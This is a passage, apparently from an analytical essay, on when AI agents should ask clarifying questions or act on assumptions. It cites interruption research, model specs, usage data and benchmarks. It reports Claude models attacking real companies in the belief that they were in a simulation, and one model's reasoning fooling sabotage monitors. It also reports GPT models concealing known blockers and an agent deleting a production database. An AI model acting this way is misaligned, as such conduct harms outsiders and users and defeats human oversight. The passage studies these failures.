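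In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September, it revised that explanation, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. In several places, the original had responded to such evidence by noting that its next step would work whether the setting was real or simulated. The step would have worked for the task either way, but it would harm outsiders if the setting was real.

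An agent can reasonably start by believing its instructions. Suppose they lead it to assign a 99% probability to being in a simulation, and it then sees three independent clues, each ten times as likely in a real setting as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to about 50% after two clues and 9% after three. An agent that explains away each clue separately can stay at 99% indefinitely.

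Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable from the test network and shared a name with the fictional target. It almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so asking whether it had permission would probably have changed its behaviour. Anthropic considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude isn't told to carry out an attack.

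### Why an unreported assumption costs more

A wrong assumption usually does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, because people build further work on the result and the chance to undo it may expire. With Railway's 48-hour delay, a mistaken deletion does almost no harm if someone catches it on the first day, but it may be permanent on the third.

The photo folder example shows roughly how much time an agent can save the user by stating the rule it followed. Suppose the agent deletes photos on its best guess, which has a 0.375 chance of being wrong, and the recycle bin empties itself after 48 hours. A wrong deletion loses the user two minutes if they notice in time and 500 if they don't. Perhaps they notice in time nine times out of ten if the agent states its rule, but only three times out of ten if it just says it has finished. The expected loss is then about 19 minutes with the rule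 stated and 131 without. Asking first would take one minute, much less time than either.

Agents don't always report such things, even when they know about them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that the two models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The summary that Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* refers to *known* obstacles, so the models had noticed the problems they failed to report. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

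Suppose a user asks an agent for total sales from four regional files, and one is missing. The agent might add up the other three or use last year's file for the fourth region. Either could be a sensible stopgap, and a user who knows about it can supply the missing file in a minute. But if the agent gives only the total, the user has no reason to doubt it and may put it in a budget. By the time someone finds the error, they may have to correct the budget and every decision based on it.

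An agent that presents its assumption as fact may also persuade the reader to share the mistake. Anthropic found this when it tested whether new automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the cybersecurity incidents. The monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning convinced them that the setting was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The agent should report what it checked as well as what it assumed. A user who reads "I used last year's figures for the north because this year's file was missing" can correct that choice, but wouldn't know to do so if the agent wrote only "All four regions are included."

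At PocketOS, the agent needed to disclose its assumption before the deletion, since even an honest report afterward would have come too late. One sentence would have been enough: "I'm about to delete this volume, which I think only staging uses, but I haven't checked."

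## What does a question cost, and at what point should it come?

The calculations so far include only the one minute the user needs to read and answer a question. A question also interrupts what people are doing, and it can change how carefully they read whatever the agent produces next. But the longer an agent works without an answer, the more of its work the answer may overturn.

### What an interruption does to people

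Researchers were measuring the effects of interruptions long before language models existed. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German students, play a human resources manager with a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails. During two batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. The questions were about human resources in one batch and unrelated topics in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

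Not counting the interruptions themselves, people finished the emails faster in the interrupted rounds, in about 20.5 minutes instead of 22.8, and made no more errors. But they found the work harder. On 20-point scales, stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9, and frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5.

Questions on the same topic as the emails were about as stressful as questions about hot dogs. This suggests that an agent's clarifying questions still burden the user, even though they are always about the task. The comparison overstates the problem a little, though, because the supervisor's questions didn't help the person answering them, while a good clarifying question saves the user from a wrong result.

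Mark (2008) also reported a much larger figure from observing people at work, who took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to an interrupted task. They worked on about two other things in between. The figure therefore measures how long people stayed away from the task, and it would be a mistake to use it to estimate the disruption caused by a one-minute question.

The timing of an interruption also matters. For *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Sixteen people then edited documents, summarized videos and looked up publications. Sometimes a news item filled the screen and they had to pick a headline for it. They reported 56% more annoyance and 49% more frustration when it appeared in the middle of a step than when it appeared between steps, and they rated the interruptions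 between steps 43% more respectful of their work. The timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took, so a badly timed question may reduce the user's goodwill toward the agent even if it causes little delay.

Programmers also seem more receptive to unrequested help when it comes at a natural break in their work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study with 229 such offers, developers engaged with 52% of those that came as they were committing finished work, but only 31% of those that came just after they had rejected an edit by the AI. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) likewise found that offers worked best at the boundary between parts of a task.

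However, people differ in when they want to be asked questions. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes people teaching a household robot where their belongings go. One participant enjoyed chatting while tidying and felt more interrupted by questions afterwards. Another preferred to answer later, "in a comfortable place". A third had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first.

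An agent should time its questions to breaks in the user's work, such as the moment right after the user sends the request. Ten minutes later, the user is probably in the middle of something else, even if the agent has just reached a convenient place to stop.

### Which questions tire people most

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the burden of questions more finely than by counting them. Their cost for a whole conversation is

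A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)]

where the sum runs over the agent's questions. Each question costs one unit. The term e(q) adds up to one more if the question is hard to read, and w(q) adds up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the user had already answered it or the agent could have looked it up. A language model scores both terms.

To check the formula against human judgement, two annotators compared pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. The annotators' choices agreed with the full formula 75% of the time and with the "not worth asking" score alone 73.6% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choices 56.7% of the time, barely better than chance. People apparently mind a pointless question more than a long one. The annotators read conversations with simulated users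 and were not interrupted in their own work, so the study measures how tiring a conversation looks to a reader.

Zhang and colleagues also limited how many questions agents could ask in customer service and shopping tasks. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session and scored 49.4 out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
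|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |

The paper's headline result is that agents with a limit on questions kept 86–94% of their score. This understates the effect of the limits, because agents that never ask already earn much of that score. The last column is more informative. With one question, agents kept about half the benefit of asking for about a quarter of the cost, so later questions added less for their cost than the first.

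### How questions change the way people check

People may read an answer less carefully if the agent asked them questions first. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and used the replies in its recommendation. In both groups, two of the three recommendations broke a requirement that the person had in front of them. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

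Only 17% of people agreed that answering the questions took extra effort, and the group that answered them was more satisfied with the assistant. But that group spent less time reviewing each recommendation (55 seconds, against 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, against 39%). They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%, against 43% for faults elsewhere). They may have felt that the matter was settled, or the personalization may have made the recommendation look well considered, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

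They also accepted more of the *correct* recommendations, 76% compared with 61%. The gap in acceptance rates between correct and faulty recommendations was therefore about the same in both groups. The questions made people more willing to accept either kind, but no worse at telling them apart.

If people accept 52% of an agent's errors after it asks questions and 39% otherwise, asking reduces the number of accepted errors only if it makes errors more than a quarter rarer (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). A question about which photos to delete should easily do that, but one about a minor preference may not, even though the user will still feel better understood. An agent that has asked about part of a task should therefore check that part itself against the user's stated requirements, as Zheng and colleagues also recommend.

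### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Coding agents have traditionally interrupted people most often to ask for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August 2026.

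A high approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, because most commands are safe and approving them is correct. An experiment in the August report is better evidence. It showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt during a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. But low stakes don't explain why testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after seeing more prompts.

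Each needless prompt takes a few seconds and makes the user a little less likely to notice the prompt that matters. The one-minute figure doesn't include this second effect.

A user in a hurry can approve a permission prompt such as "Run this command?" with one key and without reading it, but they can't answer a clarifying question such as "All the blurry ones, or only those from 2019?" with an automatic yes.

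Claude Code users rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Approving a plan is closer to answering a question about what the user wants, so the 93% figure doesn't show that people would answer clarifying questions without thinking. Part of the difference is probably because plans are wrong more often than single commands, but people clearly do push back on some requests.

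The photo folder example shows how much the form of a question can matter. After one example, deleting photos based on the agent's best guess had an expected loss of 187.5 minutes. A clarifying question removes that loss if the user answers it correctly. If the agent instead asks "Delete these 20 photos?" and the user catches a wrong deletion as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands, the prompt reduces the expected loss by about 25 minutes, or by about nine minutes if it follows 50 other prompts.

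Asking can also create a security risk. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, May 2026), a study of ten models, found that agents were more susceptible to malicious instructions while waiting for clarification than while working from a complete request.

### What happens when the answer comes late

An agent that decides to ask must also choose when. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) measures how the value of an answer changes as the work goes on.

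The researchers took 84 underspecified tasks from LHAW, the benchmark by Pu and colleagues. Thirty-six were short jobs with software tools (MCP-Atlas), 30 were office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany), and 18 were repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro). For each task, the researchers first gave an agent the complete instructions and counted its actions. The agent then worked from the incomplete version and received the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." In another set of runs, the agent never received the missing fact.

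The agents had no way to ask, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed anything missing. Each benchmark tested three or four models, with three attempts per condition, for a total of 6,048 runs. The measure was *pass@3*, the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself to an approach. If C(t) is the share of the work up to time t that depends on the missing fact, and VOI(t) is the value of information at that time, they propose the bound

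VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

An answer can improve only the work that is still open. If it would have saved the user 20 minutes at the start, it can save at most 14 once the agent has committed 30% of the work, and it may save less because the agent also has to reconcile the answer with what it has already done. The burden of asking doesn't shrink in the same way. A question that would have saved the user five minutes at the start and takes one minute to answer can stop being worthwhile once the agent has committed 80% of the work.

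The bound assumes that the agent can't undo committed work. An agent that copied the photos instead of moving them could delete the copies and start again, so a late answer might be nearly as useful as an early one. Time spent doesn't count as committed work by itself, so an agent that has only read files for ten minutes still has C = 0.

From this, the researchers predicted that answers about the goal would lose value fastest, because every later step depends on the goal. Answers about inputs should fade more slowly, since only some steps use the missing data and the agent may find it by exploring. A late constraint might clash with finished work. These are the pass@3 scores for the groups of tasks that can say most about timing:

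| Tasks and missing fact | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Software tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Office work, goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Office work, input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
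| Software repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Software repair, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Software repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The clearest result is for missing goals in the tool tasks. An agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as one with complete instructions. Learning it at 30% gave only a quarter of the benefit, and learning it at 70% gave none. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suited to spreadsheets. Without more detail, all three models chose JSON, which programmers use, instead of CSV. When the correction came halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

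On the same benchmark, supplying a missing input lost value more gradually as it came later, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that it stays useful until about halfway through the task. The evidence for this is thin, because the score was 0.36 when the input came at the halfway point and 0.33 when it never came, a difference of about one of the 28 combinations of task and model. The software repairs support the conclusion better, with a score of 0.79 at the halfway point and 0.63 when the input never came.

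In the office tasks, agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, so an answer could do little to improve their results. The table leaves out two groups with missing constraints, where complete instructions made no difference, and the groups with missing context, which were very small.

### Is a late answer worse than none?

In the abstract, Gulati and colleagues write that asking for any kind of clarification after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than never asking. Their results for software repair don't fit that claim. An agent that learned a missing constraint 90% of the way through scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 if it never learned it. In the three software rows above, all 15 scores with a supplied fact are higher than the score without it. Later in the paper, the researchers acknowledge that learning constraints late still helped on these tasks.

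There are reasons to be cautious about the late gains. Some repairs took a single action with complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment and the "90%" message wasn't late. The groups are also small, with 21 to 31 combinations of task and model. The latest point at which an answer produced a statistically significant gain was 30%, and only for missing goals and constraints that were critical to the outcome. But the researchers tested only for gains, so the paper has no significance test showing that late answers do harm.

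A late answer can cause trouble in some cases. In one office task, the agent learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, and it sometimes introduced rounding errors when it rescaled the tables. Late answers may do less harm in code, because an agent can rewrite a function without leaving traces of the old one. For software agents that learned a constraint at 90%, the answer kept about half of its original value (0.12 of 0.25), so if the bound holds, they had committed only about half of the work that depended on it.

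An agent that discovers a missing restriction when it is 60% done should first stop doing anything the restriction might forbid. Even this late in the task, it should then apply the usual test and ask the question if the answer is worth more than the interruption.

Late answers also waste computation. Gulati and colleagues measured what share of the agent's actions before the answer never appeared in runs with complete instructions. In the office tasks, this share rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% mark to 22% when it came at the 90% mark. In the tool tasks, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits, because exploration counts as waste even when the agent learned from it.

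### When the models chose to ask

In a further 300 sessions on office tasks, the researchers gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and let them decide when to use it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three models date from late 2025 and are about a year old.

The models' instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the tool to ask for it. That makes Gemini's failure to ask more striking, and the other two models might ask less often in ordinary use, without that prompting.

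On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. For missing goals, that follows if the steep decline in the tool tasks also applies to other tasks. But these sessions used office tasks, where the timing of an answer about the goal had made no measurable difference. For missing inputs, 43% is within the window the paper recommends.

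Asking more often was not associated with a higher success rate. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to show that Claude asked better questions.

### Ask at once or look first?

The results for missing goals favour asking almost immediately. The user is also likely to still be at the keyboard and thinking about the task at that point. If the agent waits, it may pull them out of other work or sit idle for an hour until they see the message.

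But an agent that asks before it looks will ask for things it could have found on its own, and Zhang and colleagues found that avoidable questions are the ones that tire people. It may also ask about the wrong thing, because it can find some gaps only by exploring.

The user's answer usually loses very little value if the agent looks around briefly before asking. In the office tasks, the first 10% of actions contained no wasted work, because the agent had to open a browser and find the right page whatever the user wanted.

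How long the agent should look depends on how likely it is to find the answer and on how much more of the user's time the question will take if it comes later. Suppose a question takes the user one minute if asked now and three if asked after they have turned to something else. If p is the chance that looking settles the matter, looking first takes 3 × (1 − p) minutes of the user's time on average, which is less than one minute only if p is above two thirds. Searching for "the latest dataset" on a tidy shared drive might have that high a chance of success, but searching is unlikely to reveal whether the user wants a summary for the board or for the engineers. If looking takes only a few seconds, the user hasn't moved on and the question still takes one minute, so the agent should look first even when p is small.

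If the goal is missing, the agent should look briefly at what is available and ask before it builds anything. If an input is missing, it can search for longer, as long as it doesn't start work that depends on that input. If a constraint is missing, it should ask before the first action that the constraint might forbid. That action could come at the end of the task, such as sending an email the agent has drafted.

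When an agent finds several gaps at once, asking about them in one message interrupts the user less often than asking about each separately. But a combined message is harder to answer, and Zhang and colleagues' reading score penalizes questions that bundle several requests. The agent can keep the message short by leaving out anything it can safely assume. While it waits, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, such as the four photos that fit either rule.

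## What do developers tell their assistants to do, and how often do the assistants ask in use?

Companies that train assistants have to decide in advance when their models should ask and when they should guess. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, a long document of rules and worked examples, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both also write guides for developers who build agents on their models, and some of the advice in those guides favors acting much more strongly than the Model Spec or the constitution does.

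### OpenAI's Model Spec

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants.

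In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't foresee, and that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. If GPT expects the user to regret a request, such as sending an angry email, it can say so, but the user decides. According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should also try to cover several readings of an ambiguous request, and ask or offer a safer alternative where needed.

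In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) illustrated a misunderstood task with an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI listed this separately from errors of execution, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, because the assistant correctly carries out the wrong plan. It advised working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and asking where appropriate. Sorting the files into folders would suit most people who ask for a clean-up, but deleting them would suit very few.

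The 2026 version classifies both kinds of error as "failures originating with GPT". Mowshowitz would have kept them apart, and one practical reason to do so is that a clarifying question can prevent the first kind but not the second.

The 2025 version tells the assistant to decide when to ask by weighing how harmful a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. This is the value-of-information comparison without numbers. The assistant should first try to find the missing information in context, in files or on the web. If a step is logically necessary for the request, it should announce the step and carry on, but it should seek confirmation for anything the request doesn't clearly imply. It should normally make an attempt and tell the user what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too harmful or the task is too unclear. Where it can, it should ask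 and start preliminary work at the same time.

OpenAI's examples show where it draws the line:

| Request | What the assistant should do | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | A generic card would hardly help |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others | The user can correct a wrong guess at once |
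| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless its memory shows which one the user supports | Three well-known teams share the name |
| Translate Python into JavaScript and output only code | Translate it, and note the assumed environment in a code comment | A program may be waiting for the output |
| Unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails | Offer to show a list first, and to archive emails instead of deleting them | Mistakes could be hard to undo |

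The Rochester and Giants examples differ little. Both names could refer to several things, and a wrong answer to either would take seconds to correct. The bad answer in the Giants example gives the San Francisco roster without mentioning any other team, so its fault may be that it guesses without saying so. OpenAI doesn't show how it would judge the same answer with the assumption stated. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have such obvious answers that readers learn little from them about hard cases.

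For longer tasks, the 2025 version requires an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers what the assistant may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything. Before booking, the assistant lists what it plans to do and asks for corrections. The list includes non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, none of which the user mentioned, so the user can see these guesses and change them. OpenAI also warns that a scope can be too narrow, because people who must confirm trivial actions learn to confirm everything. Anthropic later measured this approval fatigue.

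### Which rules can a developer switch off?

Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule. Users and developers can override a user-level rule only explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. In 2025, the advice on clarifying questions was a guideline, while the duty to control side effects was a root-level rule. That duty includes preferring actions that can be undone, making backups before irreversible steps and doing trial runs.

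The 2026 version moves control of side effects down to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he cites an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already authorize. If asking is still a guideline, it remains easier to override than the rule on side effects, which is useful. For example, a developer who writes "work through the whole list without stopping" has implicitly turned off most questions, but hasn't explicitly told the agent to be careless about deleting things.

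Under one rule that is still at root level, GPT must treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. That exception would have applied in the cybersecurity incidents involving Claude models, where the prompts described the environment as simulated, so the rule would not have helped.

### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. In the photo folder, an agent would be taking "do the rest like this" too literally if it moved only the next photo, and too liberally if it also renamed the files and removed duplicates.

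The constitution also covers long tasks that Claude carries out alone. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI's rules are similar, so the two companies differ more in how they describe a good assistant than in what they want it to do.

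Neither document guarantees the behaviour. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 was running Claude Opus 4.6, three months after Anthropic had published that advice. OpenAI admits in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't fully follow the Spec either. The company usually writes the rules to describe how it expects its models to behave within about three months, and training can lag behind, teach the wrong lesson or miss rare situations. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that only actual use can show how closely the models comply.

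### What the guides for coding agents recommend

OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 includes sample instructions for developers who want an agent to work more independently. Under these instructions, the agent should never hand the task back because it is uncertain. It should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and record the assumption for the user to read afterwards. The stated reason is that the agent can always adjust later.

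That is true of most edits to code but not of most deletions, so the same guide recommends different thresholds for different tools. An agent should check with the user about a payment or a file deletion even when it is only slightly uncertain, but about a search only when it is very uncertain. This applies the *c / L* rule to each tool. A developer who copies only the instruction to keep going will get an agent that guesses about deletions as readily as about searches.

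Anthropic's prompting advice for Claude gives developers two opposite sample prompts. One tells the model to infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear, and to use its tools to find missing details. The other tells it not to change files until the user clearly asks for changes. Users may never see which prompt the developer chose, so they may not know whether a vague request will produce advice or edits.

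Some coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, also have a built-in tool for asking the user questions. In Claude Code, the model can present a question with a few options, and the user can pick one or type a different answer. Barnaby and colleagues' volunteers answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than any other kind, and the free-text box lets the user state a rule that the agent hadn't considered.

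### Chats, supervised sessions and overnight runs

A single default can't suit every setting, because the trouble caused by a question or a wrong guess depends on where the user is. In a chat, the user is present and reading, so they can answer a question in seconds, but they can correct a wrong guess almost as quickly. The assistant can usually answer and state its assumption, and should save its questions for cases like the Valentine's card, where almost any guess would be wrong.

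In a supervised coding session, the user may be reading each change or doing something else. Version control makes most code edits easy to reverse, which favours carrying on without asking, but commands can reach databases and other services where changes can't be undone. So the agent has good reason to act freely inside the project and ask before acting outside it.

An overnight run shifts the balance between asking and guessing the most. Suppose an agent discovers at 11 p.m. that a request fits two rules, and the user will be back at 8 a.m. If the agent stops to ask, it loses nine hours of work. Suppose instead that it follows its best guess, which has a 0.375 chance of being wrong, and that a wrong guess makes the whole night's work useless. It then loses 3.4 hours on average, so it should continue on its guess as long as the user can throw the result away. Sometimes it can do better by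 preparing both versions. In the photo folder, it could copy the blurry photos into one new folder and the 2019 photos into another, and let the user pick in the morning.

None of this justifies deleting photos at 11 p.m. The deletion can wait until morning with almost no harm, while a mistake could be permanent and would go unnoticed for nine hours. The agent can list the files and wait for the user's answer before deleting anything. Better still, it could look through the folder and ask before the user goes to bed, which is in effect the purpose of OpenAI's agreed scope.

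### How often Claude Code asks

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its agents. The study analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. To protect privacy, Anthropic relied on automated analysis, and Claude did much of the classification.

A *turn* in the study runs from a user's message until Claude stops working. Most turns are short, and only one in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. On the most complex tasks, Claude reportedly stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones.

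Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* relays the main reasons for both kinds of stop:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | Claude seemed stuck or slow | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

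Only the 13% are clearly questions about what the user meant. If that share also holds for the most complex tasks, Claude asked about a vague request in about 2% of turns. Some of the choices between approaches must also have concerned unstated preferences, such as whether to favour speed or simplicity, but others were probably technical matters on which the user had no opinion. By the same rough estimate, people interrupted to supply missing context in another 2% of turns. In some of those turns, Claude perhaps should have asked first.

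CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* reports that new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which suggests that they step in when something looks wrong instead of checking each step. They still leave more than 90% of steps alone, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The same article reports that, on the API, some form of human oversight covers 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The agent's own questions therefore matter most in complex tasks, where people oversee a smaller share of its actions.

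### What the usage figures leave open

Anthropic's counts don't show whether asking a question in 16.4% of turns is too often, too rarely or about right. They don't include how many of those turns contained a real gap, whether Claude could have filled it by looking, or whether the answer changed what Claude did. They also miss the times Claude should have asked but silently guessed, because those turns look the same in the logs as turns in which nothing was missing. Interruptions reveal only the wrong guesses that someone noticed while Claude was still working.

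We also can't conclude much from comparing Claude's questions with people's interruptions, because people can't interrupt when they're away from the keyboard and don't need to when Claude has just asked them something. If Claude asked fewer questions, people might interrupt more, or they might accept more wrong results.

Darwin AI, a company that sells AI agents, concludes that a model that asks when uncertain is inherently safer than one that always assumes it is right. That is plausible but goes further than the figures support. In one scaffold in Ji and colleagues' test, the model that asked three times as often overstepped just as much. A model can ask many questions about which approach to take and still guess which database to delete.

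Anthropic suggests that people give agents less latitude than the agents could handle. It compares the length of Claude's turns with tests by METR, an evaluation group, in which a model succeeded half of the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that the two measurements aren't directly comparable, since METR's tests involve no interaction with a person and no real consequences. They measure how much work an agent can do once the task is settled, but even a capable programmer can build the wrong thing if the client forgot to mention a requirement.

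The data are also from before March 2026, and both the models and Claude Code's default settings have changed since.

### Should the default lean towards acting or asking?

People who favour acting before asking point out that users can correct an assistant's work, and that a draft or trial version helps them discover what they want. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so even a small burden from questions in each turn becomes a large one over a month. Experienced users seem to prefer that Claude act first, since they let it run and step in when they see a problem.

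The case for asking starts with the problems that users miss. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted many faulty recommendations, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. People usually delegate a task to avoid thinking about its details, and an agent's wrong assumptions are often about those details. Experienced users let most steps go ahead without intervening, which may mean either that the steps were fine or that nobody checked them.

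Much of the disagreement comes down to one number, the chance that the user will notice a wrong assumption in time. Call it *d*. In the photo folder, a wrong move takes the user two minutes to undo if they notice it and 20 minutes of searching in the spring if they don't. With a 0.375 chance of being wrong, guessing loses

0.375 × [2d + 20(1 − d)] minutes

on average, and asking takes one minute. Guessing is better only if *d* is above 0.96. If users notice 61% of wrong assumptions, roughly the rate at which Zheng and colleagues' participants avoided accepting a fault when the assistant had asked them nothing, guessing loses about 3.4 minutes. An agent that is 90% sure of the rule can afford much less attentive users, because guessing is then better whenever *d* is above 0.56.

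The agent can raise *d* by stating its assumption in the first line of its message, where the user is more likely to notice it than in a log of 20 file operations.

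## Do current agents ask when they should?

Researchers can't tell from usage logs how often an agent should have asked, so they remove details from tasks that agents can already do and give the agent a way to ask for what's missing. The agent has to notice the gap, ask about it and use the answer, and it can fail at any step.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

HiL-Bench, which Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues introduced in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), has 300 tasks. In half of them the agent changes real software, and in the other half it writes a database query to answer a question. Annotators hid three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all:

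- In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick.
- In 36%, the request is ambiguous. "Countries in the Middle East" can mean different lists to different users.
- In 22%, the instructions contradict each other. A request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in the south.

The annotators could leave out a detail only if it appeared nowhere in the agent's files and was very hard to guess. They couldn't leave out the number of times a program should retry, for instance, because an experienced developer would guess three. As a check, the researchers kept only tasks that models almost always failed without asking and that at least one model could usually solve when given all the missing details. Guessing is therefore nearly always a mistake on this test, which isn't true of ordinary requests.

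The agent can't see most of the gaps at the start. For example, it has to open the database and find seven similar rating columns before it can ask which one the user means by "overall" rating. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask for clarification, but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. The test covered only one model and one kind of task, but it shows the limits of asking everything up front. Gulati and colleagues found that an early question does work well for a missing goal.
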